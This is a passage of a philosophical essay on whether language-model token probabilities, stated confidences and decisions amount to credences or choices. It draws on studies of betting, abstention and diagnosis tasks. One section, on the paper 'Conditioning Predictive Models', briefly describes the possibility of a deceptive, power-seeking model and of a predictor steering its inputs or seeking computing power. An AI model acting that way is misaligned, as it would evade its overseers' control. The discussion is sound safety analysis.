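| 2 | 0.62 | 0.38 |

At temperature 1, the odds on "heads" are e^(2 − 1), or about 2.7 to 1. Halving the temperature squares the odds, to about 7.4 to 1. As the temperature approaches 0, the token with the highest score gets nearly all the probability, and at very high temperatures all tokens become almost equally likely.

A sampling program outside the network then draws a token at random according to the network's probabilities, adds it to the text and feeds the longer text back into the network.

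### How training on log loss works

During pretraining, the first stage of training, developers run the network on human-written text and compare its next-token distribution with the token that actually comes next. The log loss is −ln x, where x is the probability the network gave that token.

Suppose that texts beginning "The coin landed on" continue with "heads" in a proportion p of cases and with "tails" in the rest. If the network gives "heads" a probability of x, its average loss is

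L = −p ln x − (1 − p) ln(1 − x).

The slope of L is −p/x + (1 − p)/(1 − x). This is negative when x is below p, zero when x equals p and positive when x is above p, so the average loss is lowest at x = p. With p = 0.7, the figures are:

| Probability given to "heads" | Loss if "heads" comes next | Loss if "tails" comes next | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.7 | 0.36 | 1.20 | 0.61 |
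| 0.9 | 0.11 | 2.30 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 0 | Infinite | Infinite |

Log loss is therefore a proper scoring rule, like de Finetti's quadratic penalty, though it punishes misplaced certainty much more harshly.

After each batch of text, an algorithm changes the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss, without using the value of p. This raises the score of "heads" in proportion to 1 − x if the next token was "heads", and lowers it in proportion to x if the next token was "tails". The average change is proportional to p(1 − x) − (1 − p)x, which simplifies to p − x. The score therefore tends to rise while x is below p and fall while x is above p, and it settles where x equals p. The match is only approximate in practice, because the same parameters have to predict a vast range of texts.

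### Four probabilities for one coin

The proportion p describes texts about coins, and a coin may behave differently from the texts about it. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?*, use a biased coin to distinguish three things a user might want from a model. Suppose that the coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, but that 80 per cent of the coin tosses people write about come up heads. A model could then face these tasks:

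- Continue the sentence "The coin landed on". A network that has learned its training text well will give "heads" a probability of 0.8.
- State the chance of heads. The right answer is "60 per cent".
- Guess the result of a toss nobody has seen. The best policy is to answer "heads" every time, which is right in 60 per cent of cases. Answering "heads" only 60 per cent of the time would be right in 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52 per cent.

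A good guesser should therefore give the word "heads" a probability close to 1, even though that guess has only a 60 per cent chance of being right. The three numbers differ because they measure different things.

Patterns in text do not always match the world. Wagner and Abend cite findings that models lean towards "heads" even when the prompt describes the coin as fair, and tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because writers seldom mention that a banana is yellow.

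Wagner and Abend argue that many researchers have overlooked these differences. Some treat the probability of an answer's words as the model's confidence that the answer is true, and conclude that models become overconfident after developers train them to follow instructions. Wagner and Abend reply that a model trained to give the best answer should produce it nearly every time, however uncertain the answer is. This is convincing if the training rewards only correct answers. If the training also rewards caution or variety, no simple rule determines what the probabilities should be.

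Altogether, four things might pass for the model's probability of heads:

| Kind of probability | Example | What else affects it |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | The network gives "heads" 0.8 as the next token | The wording of the prompt and the temperature |
| Frequency of sampled answers | The model writes "heads" in about 94 runs out of 100 at temperature 0.5 | The temperature and any limits on which tokens the program may draw |
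| Stated probability | The model writes "60 per cent" | The wording of the question and the luck of the draw |
| Internal state | A pattern of activity in the network that varies with how likely heads is | The method researchers use to read it |

When a language model states a probability, the tokens it writes also have probabilities. Asked for the chance of heads, the model might give "60" a probability of 0.5, "50" a probability of 0.3 and "70" a probability of 0.2. The probability that it will write "60 per cent" is then 0.5, which differs from the 0.6 probability of heads stated in that answer.

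### What "choice" adds to "output"

An output is whatever a system produces from its input, such as the figure on a calculator's display. An output is a choice if an agent had alternatives and took this one because of what it wanted and expected to happen. If the agent had wanted something else, it might have chosen differently on the same evidence. Ann's forecast of rain was a choice in this sense, because a bonus led her to raise it from 0.7 to 0.9 while her evidence and credence stayed the same.

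A single sampled token is hard to see as the network's choice. At temperature 1 in the first example, the program writes "heads" 73 per cent of the time and "tails" 27 per cent. An agent that maximises expected utility would have no reason to pick between the words at random unless it valued them equally, since it could take the better one. If the network chooses anything, it must be the distribution. People often choose erratically too, so randomness doesn't rule out choice, but the random draw cannot be what makes the token a choice.

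A user makes a choice by lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5, which raises the probability of "heads" from 0.73 to 0.88 without changing what the network has learned about coins.

### De Finetti's penalty and the training loss

De Finetti's account looks closest to the way a language model learns, because both use a proper scoring rule to penalise probabilities. But Ann knows about de Finetti's penalty before she speaks, so it gives her a reason to state one probability rather than another.

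Log loss gives the network no such reason. An algorithm uses the loss to change the parameters after the network has computed its distribution, and nobody imposes a loss when people later use the model. Training is more like adjusting a barometer until its readings are accurate, which explains where the needle points without making its position a choice.

A defender of the comparison with Ann could point to a forecaster who retires after twenty years of receiving penalties. She may go on giving excellent forecasts although nobody scores her any more, and those forecasts are still choices. This objection correctly shows that the timing of the penalty doesn't determine whether a forecast is a choice. Her forecasts are choices because she still wants things from them. For example, she might exaggerate the chance of a storm to keep a reckless friend ashore. Whether a trained network has anything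 comparable depends on how it works after training, which we can't learn from the scoring rule alone.

Coherence doesn't either. Softmax makes every next-token distribution add up to 1, even in a network with random parameters that has learned nothing. Wagner and Abend note that stated probabilities don't have to add up to 1. A model can write "60 per cent" for heads and "50 per cent" for tails.

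The distribution also stops being a forecast in the ordinary sense once the model generates text. In pretraining, it concerns the next token of a text that already exists, so the network cannot affect the outcome. When the model generates text at temperature 1, "heads" comes next with probability 0.8 because the network gave it 0.8. Any other distribution would also match the chances, since the next token is sampled from it. Carr's yoga student is in the same position, because her chance of doing a handstand equals her credence that she will.

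### When training treats words as actions

After pretraining, developers usually adjust a model with reinforcement learning. The model writes complete responses, a person or another program rates them, and an algorithm changes the parameters to make highly rated responses more likely. In the mathematics of this method, the text so far is a *state* and the next piece of text is an *action*.

Terms such as "action" are technical here and do not imply that the network wants anything. The mathematics requires only a set of options, a rule for what follows each one, and a reward, so an engineer could also use it to tune a lift.

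Still, reinforcement learning changes what the probabilities measure. Without any restraint, the highest average reward goes to a model that always gives the top-rated response. Developers therefore often add a penalty for moving too far from the pretrained distribution. With a common form of this penalty, the best new probability of each response is proportional to

old probability × e^(r/β),

where r is the response's reward and β sets the strength of the penalty.

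Suppose the pretrained model was equally likely to answer "heads" or "tails", and the reward for "heads" is higher by just enough to double the odds of that answer. The probability of "heads" then rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Like Ann's betting rate of 2/3 when she ran the ice-cream stall, this number combines a probability with a value, and an observer who sees only the 2/3 cannot separate them. The analogy is imperfect because Ann herself valued the money, whereas the developer decides what earns a reward.

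Developers can also score the confidence a model writes. Suppose the model gives an answer and a number c for how likely the answer is to be right. It earns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus de Finetti's quadratic penalty on c. If an answer of this kind is right with probability p, the expected reward is

p − [(c − p)² + p(1 − p)] = p² − (c − p)².

The average score is highest when the model gives the answer most likely to be right and states a confidence, c, equal to that answer's probability of being right, p. If p is 0.7, writing "70 per cent" scores 0.49 on average, whereas writing "90 per cent" scores 0.45.

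This is much closer to de Finetti's scheme than pretraining is, because the penalty applies to a written forecast about the answer. But it still works by changing the parameters. The resulting model may be well calibrated, meaning that about 70 per cent of the answers it labels "70 per cent" are right, without the label expressing any opinion. Keeling and Street's *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024) cites a warning from Stephanie Lin and her colleagues that a model could achieve calibration simply by imitating a well-calibrated person.

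### Looking for one credence behind many answers

For Ramsey, the same credence can explain many different actions, depending on what the person wants. The traveller's credence of 0.75, for example, explains how far he will walk to check his road. A probability of 0.8 for the token "heads" directly explains only how often the model writes "heads" after a certain piece of text, and for Ramsey a tendency to produce a particular word is not a credence.

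To find a credence in Ramsey's sense, we would have to look at a range of behaviour. Suppose a model helps Ann plan an outdoor party and tells her that rain is 70 per cent likely. Rain would cost her £100 in spoiled food, and she could prevent the damage by hiring a tent for £40. Since 0.7 × £100 is more than £40, the model should advise her to hire the tent. If it could buy a perfectly reliable forecast before she decides, it should pay up to £12 of her money for one, because a 30 per cent chance of saving the £40 is worth that much. If one number explained its statement, its advice and its purchases, and continued to do so when the costs changed, there would be a case for calling that number its credence. (Researchers have begun to test models for this kind of agreement.)

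Interpretationists make a similar demand. In their survey *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026), Millière and Buckner describe an ambitious argument by Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever. Chatbot users naturally and reliably say that the chatbot answers questions, which Cappelen and Dever take as good evidence that it does. They argue that answering a question makes sense only as part of a network of beliefs and intentions, so evidence that a model answers questions is also evidence that it has beliefs and intentions. If they are right, a model's answer of "60 per cent" can be a choice.

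Not everyone sympathetic to this approach goes this far. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein examine both a model's internal representations and its dispositions to act. According to Millière and Buckner, Goldstein and Levinstein find strong evidence of representations but think it debatable whether these amount to beliefs of the kind that explain people's actions. One difficulty is that a model's answers can change when the user rewords the prompt. If a model outputs "70 per cent" when Ann asks whether it will rain and "40 per cent" when she asks whether it will stay dry, no single credence in rain accounts for both answers.

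It is also unclear whether the interpreter should assign credences to the network, to the network with a certain set of instructions, or to the character whose words it produces. The same network can continue a pessimist's diary and an optimist's letter about the same picnic, and each writer may have a steady opinion about the weather that conflicts with the other's. Lewis judged an individual by what worked best for its kind, but he was thinking of people, and each human body has only one person to interpret.

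The most serious objection is that even perfect consistency might come from imitation. People who wrote that rain was likely also wrote about taking umbrellas and hiring tents. A network that reproduces these patterns could seem to act on a credence of 0.7 even though only the writers had one.

Interpretationists can answer that it doesn't matter where a pattern came from. Children also learn from other people how to talk and act when rain is likely, and we still think they have opinions of their own. This reply works if the pattern extends to unfamiliar situations. Millière and Buckner describe a sceptical view that models succeed mainly on tasks that resemble their training examples, and evidence that superficial changes can make performance collapse. If a model became inconsistent whenever the wording was unusual, a memory for familiar cases would explain its behaviour better than a credence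 would.

Ramsey thought of beliefs as causes, so a consistent pattern of behavior would not be enough for him. On his view, the same state inside the network should help produce the statement, the advice and the purchase. Researchers have to examine the network's internal states to find out whether one does.

### Outputs as evidence of an inner state

If credence is a basic kind of inner state, as primitivists hold, then a model's outputs are at most evidence of its credences. Keeling and Street also think of credences as inner states that help to cause behaviour, though they are not committed to primitivism. They defend three claims about what researchers mean when they call a model confident, whether models have credences, and whether anyone can measure them.

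Keeling and Street argue that researchers mean it literally when they say a model is 75 per cent confident. Researchers attribute confidence in propositions, such as that David Fincher directed the film *Fight Club*, and not just in claims about which word comes next, so the phrase is not merely shorthand for a token probability. Keeling and Street add that many researchers want *honest* models, which report their own confidence accurately, rather than just a useful number, whatever lies behind it. Wanting this makes sense only if a model has some confidence to report.

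They find it plausible but unproven that language models have credences. A model's own reports of confidence are weak evidence because training makes it reproduce how people talk, including how they talk about being sure. Models' abilities are more promising evidence. One system navigated a simulated environment using text commands and then described the layout. Degrees of confidence about the environment might explain this, but so might sensitivity to statistical patterns in language.

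Researchers have also trained small programs called probes to tell from a network's internal activity whether a sentence is true, and the probes do better than chance. Keeling and Street reply that the activity might still not be belief-like. If a network had something like desires, and had stronger ones about true propositions, a probe could be detecting the strength of those desires instead. Also, a state that distinguishes true from false need not come in degrees.

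Third, they claim that the usual ways of measuring a model's credences may be unreliable even if it has them, because temperature and sampling limits distort the frequency of answers. To avoid this, they suggest using the temperature from training, normally 1, and sampling from the full distribution. But they know of no mechanism that would make the resulting frequencies match the model's credences.

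Token probabilities raise a different problem, because they attach to words and credences attach to propositions. Suppose someone asks a model whether Fincher directed *Fight Club*, and it gives these probabilities to the first word of its answer:

| First word | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.50 |
| "Sure" | 0.10 |
| "No" | 0.20 |
| "Probably" | 0.15 |
| "Triangle" | 0.05 |

Keeling and Street consider three rules for deriving a credence from figures like these. The first takes the probability of "Yes", which is 0.50. The second is better because it adds the probability of "Sure", which means the same thing here, and gets 0.60. But it still counts "Triangle" against the proposition, even though that word means neither yes nor no. The third uses only words that mean yes or no, and gives 0.60 ÷ (0.60 + 0.20) = 0.75.

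They reject this rule too, because it ignores "Probably", which does express an opinion. Including "Probably" would mean combining the 0.15 chance of writing the word with the degree of confidence it conveys, and they see no obvious way to do that. Under any rule, the numbers could also change if the user asked "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?" instead.

Their case against stated probabilities is less convincing where it relies on chance. They argue that a stated number cannot directly indicate a credence because the sampling program might have drawn a different number. But as they acknowledge, a person who is about 95 per cent sure might say "93" one day and "96" the next, and an instrument with random errors can still give good readings on average. The stronger objection is that nobody has shown that a credence in the network affects the numbers it writes, whereas we trust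 an unsteady thermometer because we know how heat moves the mercury.

### Four requirements for a belief inside the network

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Herrmann and Levinstein explain that bets and scoring rules are little help here because a model cannot receive the money an experimenter offers it, and there is no clear reason to think it would care about money if it could. They also noted that models did little except produce text. This is less true now that developers connect models to tools and set them long tasks, but a model that reads about a reward still may not want it.

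In return, researchers have advantages that no psychologist has. They can record everything that happens in the network, alter any part of it and start again from exactly the same condition. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for an internal representation of truth, a state that marks a sentence as true or false, or as likely to some degree, and that the network relies on in producing text. They propose four requirements, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

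- *Accuracy*: on subjects where the model ought to know the facts, the state should usually match them.
- *Coherence*: the attitudes it represents should roughly obey logic and the probability axioms, and should not change when someone rewords a sentence without changing its meaning.
- *Uniformity*: the same method of reading the state should work for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
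- *Use*: the state should guide what the model writes, in the way a belief would.

Levinstein and Herrmann's experiments show why a probe's accuracy is not enough to establish that it detects whether a model takes a sentence to be true. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had trained probes that seemed to detect this, using sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France" but no negations. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent. The probes had apparently picked up something that merely correlated with truth in the original sentences.

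Coherence is not enough either, because a property other than truth, such as being something most Westerners believe, could also be fairly consistent across sentences. On uniformity, Herrmann and Levinstein cite work by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark in which even closely related kinds of sentence seemed to have different patterns for truth, and call this weak evidence against a single representation of truth.

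Researchers can test whether a model uses the state by changing it and seeing what the model then writes. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella to someone who wants to stay dry. Researchers find the pattern that seems to mark "umbrellas keep people dry" as true and alter it so that it marks the sentence as false. If the model now recommends a newspaper, the pattern probably functioned as a belief. Marks and Tegmark made similar changes to a model that was judging whether statements were true.

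These requirements are a response to a common argument that models cannot have beliefs because they only predict text. Herrmann and Levinstein say this confuses the goal of training with the means a system uses to achieve it. Evolution favoured people who left more descendants, but people still came to track the truth because it was useful. Millière and Buckner call the same inference the "redescription fallacy".

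A primitivist may think the requirements are too strict. If the Zen monk can have a credence that guides nothing he does, a network might have one that fails the test of use. This is the strongest objection to relying on such a test. But if credences don't have to affect what a system does, it is hard to see what could count as evidence that a network lacks them.

Herrmann and Levinstein do not claim to have defined belief. They chose some of their requirements partly because the results would be useful to researchers. A network whose representations of truth varied from subject to subject would not meet their uniformity requirement, but they allow that it would still have beliefs in some sense.

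A state that met all four requirements would still be something like Ann's credence, which she holds even while she sleeps, rather than a choice. Meeting the requirement of use could show that a belief-like state contributed to the model's recommendation of an umbrella, but the recommendation would be a choice only if something also played the role of a desire.

### Whether a model's words state anything

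If stating a probability is the act that matters, only the text a language model produces could count, because a token probability is not a statement. If the network gives "tails" a probability of 0.2 and the program draws "heads", the model has not made a weak statement that the coin landed on tails, just as Ann does not assert something merely because she was fairly likely to say it.

Once the model writes "60 per cent", we can assess whether it has told the user anything. In *What are large language models doing* (2024), Frankish asks whether models really answer our questions or only produce text mechanically. He points out that people have reasons for conversing, since we ask because we want to know something and answer because of something we want. On this test, the model is telling the user the chance of heads only if it has a reason of that kind.

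Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) go further in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, arguing that a model's words could have literal meanings only if the model produced them with certain intentions, which models cannot plausibly have. If they are right, a model that writes "60 per cent" has not stated a probability, honestly or dishonestly, even though the user reads it as one.

But words may have meaning even if the system that produces them intends nothing. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, examine the idea that models are like photocopiers or printing presses, which pass on what people have written. A photocopied letter has the same meaning as the original, although the copier means nothing by it. They argue that even new sentences from a model could inherit meaning from human writing. They see new reference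 as a separate challenge to the idea, as when a model invents a name for something no writer has named.

If inheritance is possible, "60 per cent" can have its normal meaning, and can be false, without being the model's assertion. An automatic weather station that displays "70 per cent chance of rain" is a similar case. People reasonably rely on the display and complain if it is wrong, but they do not accuse the station of lying. The person who set it up and published its readings may be responsible for the error.

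This is the best reply to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, since it explains how a model's words can inform people even if the model has no intentions. It also means that a defender of speech acts cannot conclude that a model has told us something just because we understand its "60 per cent" and can check it against the coin. Whether the model has told us something depends on whether it has the reasons and intentions of a speaker. Cappelen and Dever answer that question by appealing to the way we naturally describe chatbots.

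### Predictors that prefer nothing

Some writers on AI safety describe a model's outputs as choices with a very narrow aim. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) lists many things a pretrained language model might be, including a collection of rules of thumb, a simulator of human writers, an agent trying to minimise its log loss, and a deceptive agent seeking power. The paper focuses on the hope that it is a predictive model of the world. It assumes that such a model is *myopic*, meaning that it chooses each output to be the best possible prediction and never makes a worse prediction now to make later ones easier.

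Suppose half of all stories of a certain kind begin with sentence A and half with sentence B. After A, the next word is always the same, but after B, it is equally likely to be any of four words. A myopic predictor gives each opening a probability of 0.5. A system that wrote the story itself and aimed to minimize its total log loss would do better to begin with A every time, because it could then predict both the opening and the next word with certainty, for a total loss of 0.

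Pretraining does not reward a network for this kind of steering, because the text already exists. If the network gave A a probability of 0.9, its average loss on the opening would rise from 0.69 to 1.20, and B would still begin half the stories. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model's early words affect the rest of its response and therefore its reward. *Conditioning Predictive Models* treats it as uncertain whether models remain predictors after reinforcement learning from human ratings.

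We can describe an ideal predictor of this kind as maximising a utility function, even though it may seem to have no goals. For each possible input, the function is highest when the output matches the correct probabilities given that input, as the ideal predictor's output always does. But the function ranks only the predictor's outputs given its inputs, not the ways the world might turn out.

An ideal predictor will give high probabilities to winning moves when its input is a record of a chess game between strong players, and to moves that throw pieces away when the record is of a variant in which players try to lose their pieces. Unlike a chess player, who wants a certain result on the board, the predictor has no preference about the board that persists from one input to the next. It therefore has no reason to act in the world to bring about a particular result, unless its input leads it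 to predict the behaviour of an agent who would.

This account has an attractive consequence for safety, but it makes "maximising utility" a very weak description, because any system fits it if we assign a utility of 1 to whatever the system does with each input and 0 to everything else. A calculator then maximises utility when it displays 4 in response to 2 + 2. Meacham and Weisberg observed about the cash machine that something isn't an agent just because we can represent it as one.

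A defender can accept this. The description is meant to contrast a system whose utility concerns only its own outputs with one that prefers some states of the world to others, and we would expect the two to behave differently. An agent that wanted to predict accurately might seek more computing power or make its surroundings more predictable, while a system that simply computes the right probabilities would do neither.

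The defender cannot use the utility function to show that each output is a choice. Ann's wish for a bonus explained why she said 0.9, and we could identify that wish independently of her forecast, for example by watching what else she did for money. The ideal predictor's utility function only restates which output goes with which input. If we imagined the predictor with a different function, we would be imagining a different predictor. So saying that it "chose" 0.8 for "heads" adds nothing to saying that its output was 0.8.

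The assumption of myopia is more informative because it rules out sacrificing present accuracy for future accuracy. But a network could satisfy it without comparing any options. In a single pass, the network computes one distribution, and the softmax formula does not compare it with alternatives. The network's earlier calculations might include such a comparison. If researchers found one whose result changed with different aims while the evidence stayed the same, they would have a reason to speak of choice, which the output alone could not give them.

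## Whether language models act on the probabilities they state

If a model tells Ann that rain is 70 per cent likely, and bases its advice on the same credence, it should also tell her to hire the tent. Researchers have run many tests of whether models' decisions match the probabilities they state. They usually ask a model for a probability in one session, ask it to make a decision that depends on the same question in another, and check whether the decision is reasonable for someone with that credence. They use separate sessions so that the model can't see its stated probability and calculate the decision from it.

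### Bets against their own forecasts

In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to bet on forecasting questions. The models ranged from small open ones, such as Llama 3.1 8B, to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The researchers first used a fair coin to check that the models could work out a good bet. The prompt gave the model an imaginary $100 and let it buy tickets for $0.25 each that pay $1 on heads. At a credence of 0.5 in heads, each ticket has an expected value of $0.50, so the model should buy some. How many it should buy depends on its utility function, which the prompt specified.

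If utility is linear, every dollar is worth the same, and the model should bet all $100. This buys 400 tickets, for an expected gain of 0.5 × $300 − 0.5 × $100 = $100, and a smaller bet has a proportionally smaller expected gain. If utility is logarithmic, losing everything is infinitely bad, so the model should hold some money back. Suppose it bets a fraction f of its money. It ends up with 1 + 3f times its original sum on heads and 1 − f times on tails, so it should choose the f that maximises

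½ ln(1 + 3f) + ½ ln(1 − f).

The slope of this expression is zero when 3/(1 + 3f) = 1/(1 − f), which gives f = 1/3.

| Bet on heads | Money if heads | Money if tails | Expected money | Change in expected log utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $100 | $100 | $100 | 0 |
| $33.33 | $200 | $66.67 | $133.33 | +0.14 |
| $50 | $250 | $50 | $150 | +0.11 |
| $100 | $400 | $0 | $200 | Minus infinity |

For any credence p above the market price m, the best fraction of wealth to bet under logarithmic utility is (p − m)/(1 − m), the Kelly criterion.

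Six of the seven models bet on the right side of the coin market every time, and GPT-4o and both versions of Gemini also bet exactly the right amount. (One worked example in the logarithmic prompt is wrong. It tells a trader with credence 0.15 in heads to bet $13.30 on tails, but her credence in tails is 0.85 and its price is 0.75, so the formula gives $40. The slip might have affected the size of some bets, but not which side was the right one.)

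The main experiment used 366 questions from Metaculus, a website where people forecast real events. One was whether OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. The researchers measured a model's confidence either by asking it for a probability or by asking it to answer "T" or "F" and comparing the probabilities of those two tokens. In a separate prompt, they told the model the market's probability, which was 0.454 for the revenue question, and asked it to bet.

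Each model bet on the side favoured by its own confidence at most 79 per cent of the time. The GPT models bet on the other side more than half the time. Under logarithmic utility, most models' bets were further from the best bet, on average, than a bet of zero would have been.

Part of this gap may come from how Pal and colleagues measured confidence. As Wagner and Abend argued, a model asked for its best guess should give the more likely answer nearly every time. Suppose a model's credence in an event is 0.6, it gives the answer "T" a probability of 0.95, and the market price is 0.7. Anyone who took 0.95 to be its credence would expect the model to bet on the event, but with a credence of 0.6 it should bet against the event. This problem with the measure cannot explain the mismatches between the models' bets and the probabilities they stated in words.

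The bet prompt could also have changed the model's estimate, the interference Ramsey warned about, because it revealed a market price and asked the model to make its own estimate again. But a sensible response to the price would rarely reverse a bet. If a model had stated 0.6 for the revenue question and moved to 0.5 on learning that the market price was 0.454, it should still bet on "yes", though it should bet less. If it moved all the way to 0.454, neither side would be better, but the prompt would still require it to bet.

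The bets were not random, however. The side a model chose under linear utility correlated at about 90 per cent with the side it chose under logarithmic utility. Something fairly stable other than the model's stated probability was guiding the bets. Pal and colleagues think it plausible both that their measures of confidence are flawed and that models have no fixed confidence that they use for every decision.

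A defender of the betting interpretation would say that these models misreported their credences rather than bet against them, because on that view a credence is a betting rate. Ramsey would also have given more weight to the bets than to the stated probabilities, just as the traveller's refusal to make a short detour outweighs his claim to be 75 per cent sure. Both responses assume that the models' outputs were really bets.

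### Answering when mistakes are expensive

Models face a more familiar kind of gamble when they can answer a question or admit that they don't know. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, told ten models that a right answer would score 1 point, a wrong answer would lose λ points and abstaining would score 0. A model with credence c in its answer can expect c − λ(1 − c) points from giving it, which is at least 0 when c is at least λ/(1 + λ). The model should therefore answer when it is at least 50 per cent confident if the penalty is 1 point, 91 per cent if it is 10 and 99 per cent if it is 100.

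The models almost never abstained, whatever the penalty. These are some of the results for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, averaged over penalties of 10 or more and scaled to allow for the size of the penalty:

| Model | Average stated confidence | Decisions that fit the stated confidence | Actual score | Score if a program had applied the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
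| GPT-5-nano | 51% | 19% | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Think | 76% | 12% | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 40% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 62% | −0.775 | −0.462 |

The last column shows how each model would have scored if a program had made its decisions, using the λ/(1 + λ) rule and the confidence the model stated. All ten models would have done better this way, so their stated confidence contained useful information that their decisions did not reflect. But a program that abstained on every question would have scored 0, which is higher than any of their scores. The models often stated very high confidence in wrong answers.

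Overconfidence also makes the third column misleading. Because the models answered nearly everything, their decisions matched their stated confidence mainly when that confidence was high enough to justify answering. This is probably why Gemini 2.5 Flash has the highest figure in that column and the lowest figure in the last column.

The models' stated confidence hardly changed as the penalty rose, which is right for a credence, because a penalty is not evidence about the answer. Their decisions should have changed, but Wang and colleagues found that even explicitly telling the models to use their confidence in deciding made almost no difference.

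Models may fail to act on the probabilities they state even when those probabilities reflect their beliefs. A quiz contestant who doesn't care about points can be 60 per cent sure of an answer and give it despite a 100-point penalty for being wrong. Training that rewards models for answering could likewise lead them to answer despite a penalty. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that a model's real confidence may match its decisions better than the probability it states does.

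Pal and colleagues asked language models 400 trivia questions and gave them an option like that of Ramsey's traveller, who could ask someone the way. The models could use a search tool that would always find the right answer, but were told to use it only if they were unsure. No particular credence counts as "unsure", so the researchers checked only whether a model searched more often when it was less confident. A score of +1 meant that it always did, 0 meant that there was no connection, and −1 meant that it always did the opposite. Most scores were positive but well below 1, and Mistral's was about 0 when the researchers used its stated confidence.

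They also told models that their answers were wrong and recorded whether the models changed them. On the same scale, GPT-4o mini scored 0.88 and GPT-4o scored 0.84 for defending the answers they were confident of, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.44. The GPT models did best on this test, even though they had so often bet against their own forecasts. So a model can act on its confidence in one situation and not in another, which makes it harder to say that one credence guides everything it does.

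### Testing beliefs without assuming what a model wants

Researchers can call a bet or an answer a mistake only if they assume that the model is trying to win money or points. Yamin, Tang and colleagues looked for tests that do not need this assumption in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026). They assumed only that an agent tends to choose options with higher expected utility, whatever its utilities are, and may choose partly at random. If such an agent's stated probabilities are its credences, its choices must meet two conditions.

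A model acts on the probabilities it states only if its choices contain no information about the outcome that those probabilities leave out. Suppose a model states a probability of 30 per cent for each of 100 patients, and 30 of them have the disease. In a separate session, it diagnoses the disease in 40 of the patients and rules it out in the other 60. If 30 per cent summarised everything the model could tell about these patients, the disease should be about equally common in both groups, with about 12 cases among the 40 and 18 among the 60. If there are instead 24 cases among the 40 and 6 among the 60, the diagnoses show that the model could distinguish between patients to whom it gave the same probability.

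The other condition is that the model's choices shift in the right direction as its stated probability rises. With two options, the model should diagnose the disease at least as often when it states 60 per cent as when it states 20 per cent. With more options, each one gets a number for how much better it is when the patient has the disease than when she doesn't. For example, clearing the patient might get 0, declining to diagnose 0.5 and diagnosing the disease 1. If the model chooses these in proportions of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 at a stated probability of 20 per cent, the average is 0.2. If the proportions are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 at 60 per cent, the average rises to 0.65, as it should. A model fails this condition only if the average falls at some point whatever numbers are assigned.

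Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-4 Scout on four diagnosis tasks, covering heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children. In all sixteen combinations of model and task, a statistical test found that the model's choices contained some extra information about the patients. To see how much, the researchers trained a program to predict which patients were ill from the stated probabilities, and then let it use the model's choices as well. These are the average reductions in its squared error:

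| Model | Improvement from knowing the model's choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% |
| Llama-4 Scout | 15.2% |

Some gaps were much larger than the averages. For heart disease, the improvement was 22 per cent with DeepSeek-R1. On the second condition, nine of the sixteen combinations clearly passed and only one, Llama-4 Scout on fever, clearly failed. In the other six, the evidence was consistent with choices that sometimes stayed the same when they should have moved, but never moved the wrong way.

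A model's choices can carry a little information that its stated probabilities lack, even if the model has withheld nothing. If two thermometers in the same room both have random errors, using both gives a better estimate of the temperature than using one. Similarly, if a model's stated probability and its diagnosis are both imperfect readings of one underlying estimate, the diagnosis will help to predict the disease even when the model states the probability as accurately as it can.

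Passing the tests would not prove that a model holds the credences it states. Yamin and colleagues show that if both conditions hold, some approximately rational agent with those credences would behave the same way. They also show that nobody can establish more from statements and choices without assuming something about utilities. The gambler who told her rivals "50 per cent" and then sold a bet at that price would also have passed if they had stopped watching after the sale.

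### One number behind sixteen responses

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, built the possibility of imperfect readings into their method. They looked for one hidden number per case that would predict everything a model said about it. They used 500 cases from each of three domains:

- whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, given a short medical profile
- whether a certain player is a werewolf in Werewolf, a game in which players have secret roles
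- which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher average result

For each case, the researchers asked for sixteen responses in separate sessions. One was a numerical probability, two were ratings of how likely the event was, and thirteen were decisions, such as whether to screen the patient. Twelve of the decisions formed four sets of three, and each set presented the same probability threshold in three ways. In one set, the model could accept a bet that wins 2 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 otherwise. The bet is worth accepting at any credence z of at least 1/3, since 2z − (1 − z) is then at least 0. The same threshold follows from an instruction to screen anyone whose probability of disease is at least 33.3 per cent, and from a statement that missing a case is twice as bad as a false alarm. The other three sets used thresholds of 20, 10 and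 5 per cent.

The method assumes that each case has a hidden number z between 0 and 1. The probability that the model states should average z, and the chance that it accepts a bet or screens a patient should rise with z according to the formula

log-odds of acting = a + b × log-odds of z,

where b is positive. The researchers estimated a and b for each of the thirteen decisions using some of the cases. With the remaining cases, they inferred z from the model's three judgements of probability and used it to predict the thirteen decisions, then did the reverse.

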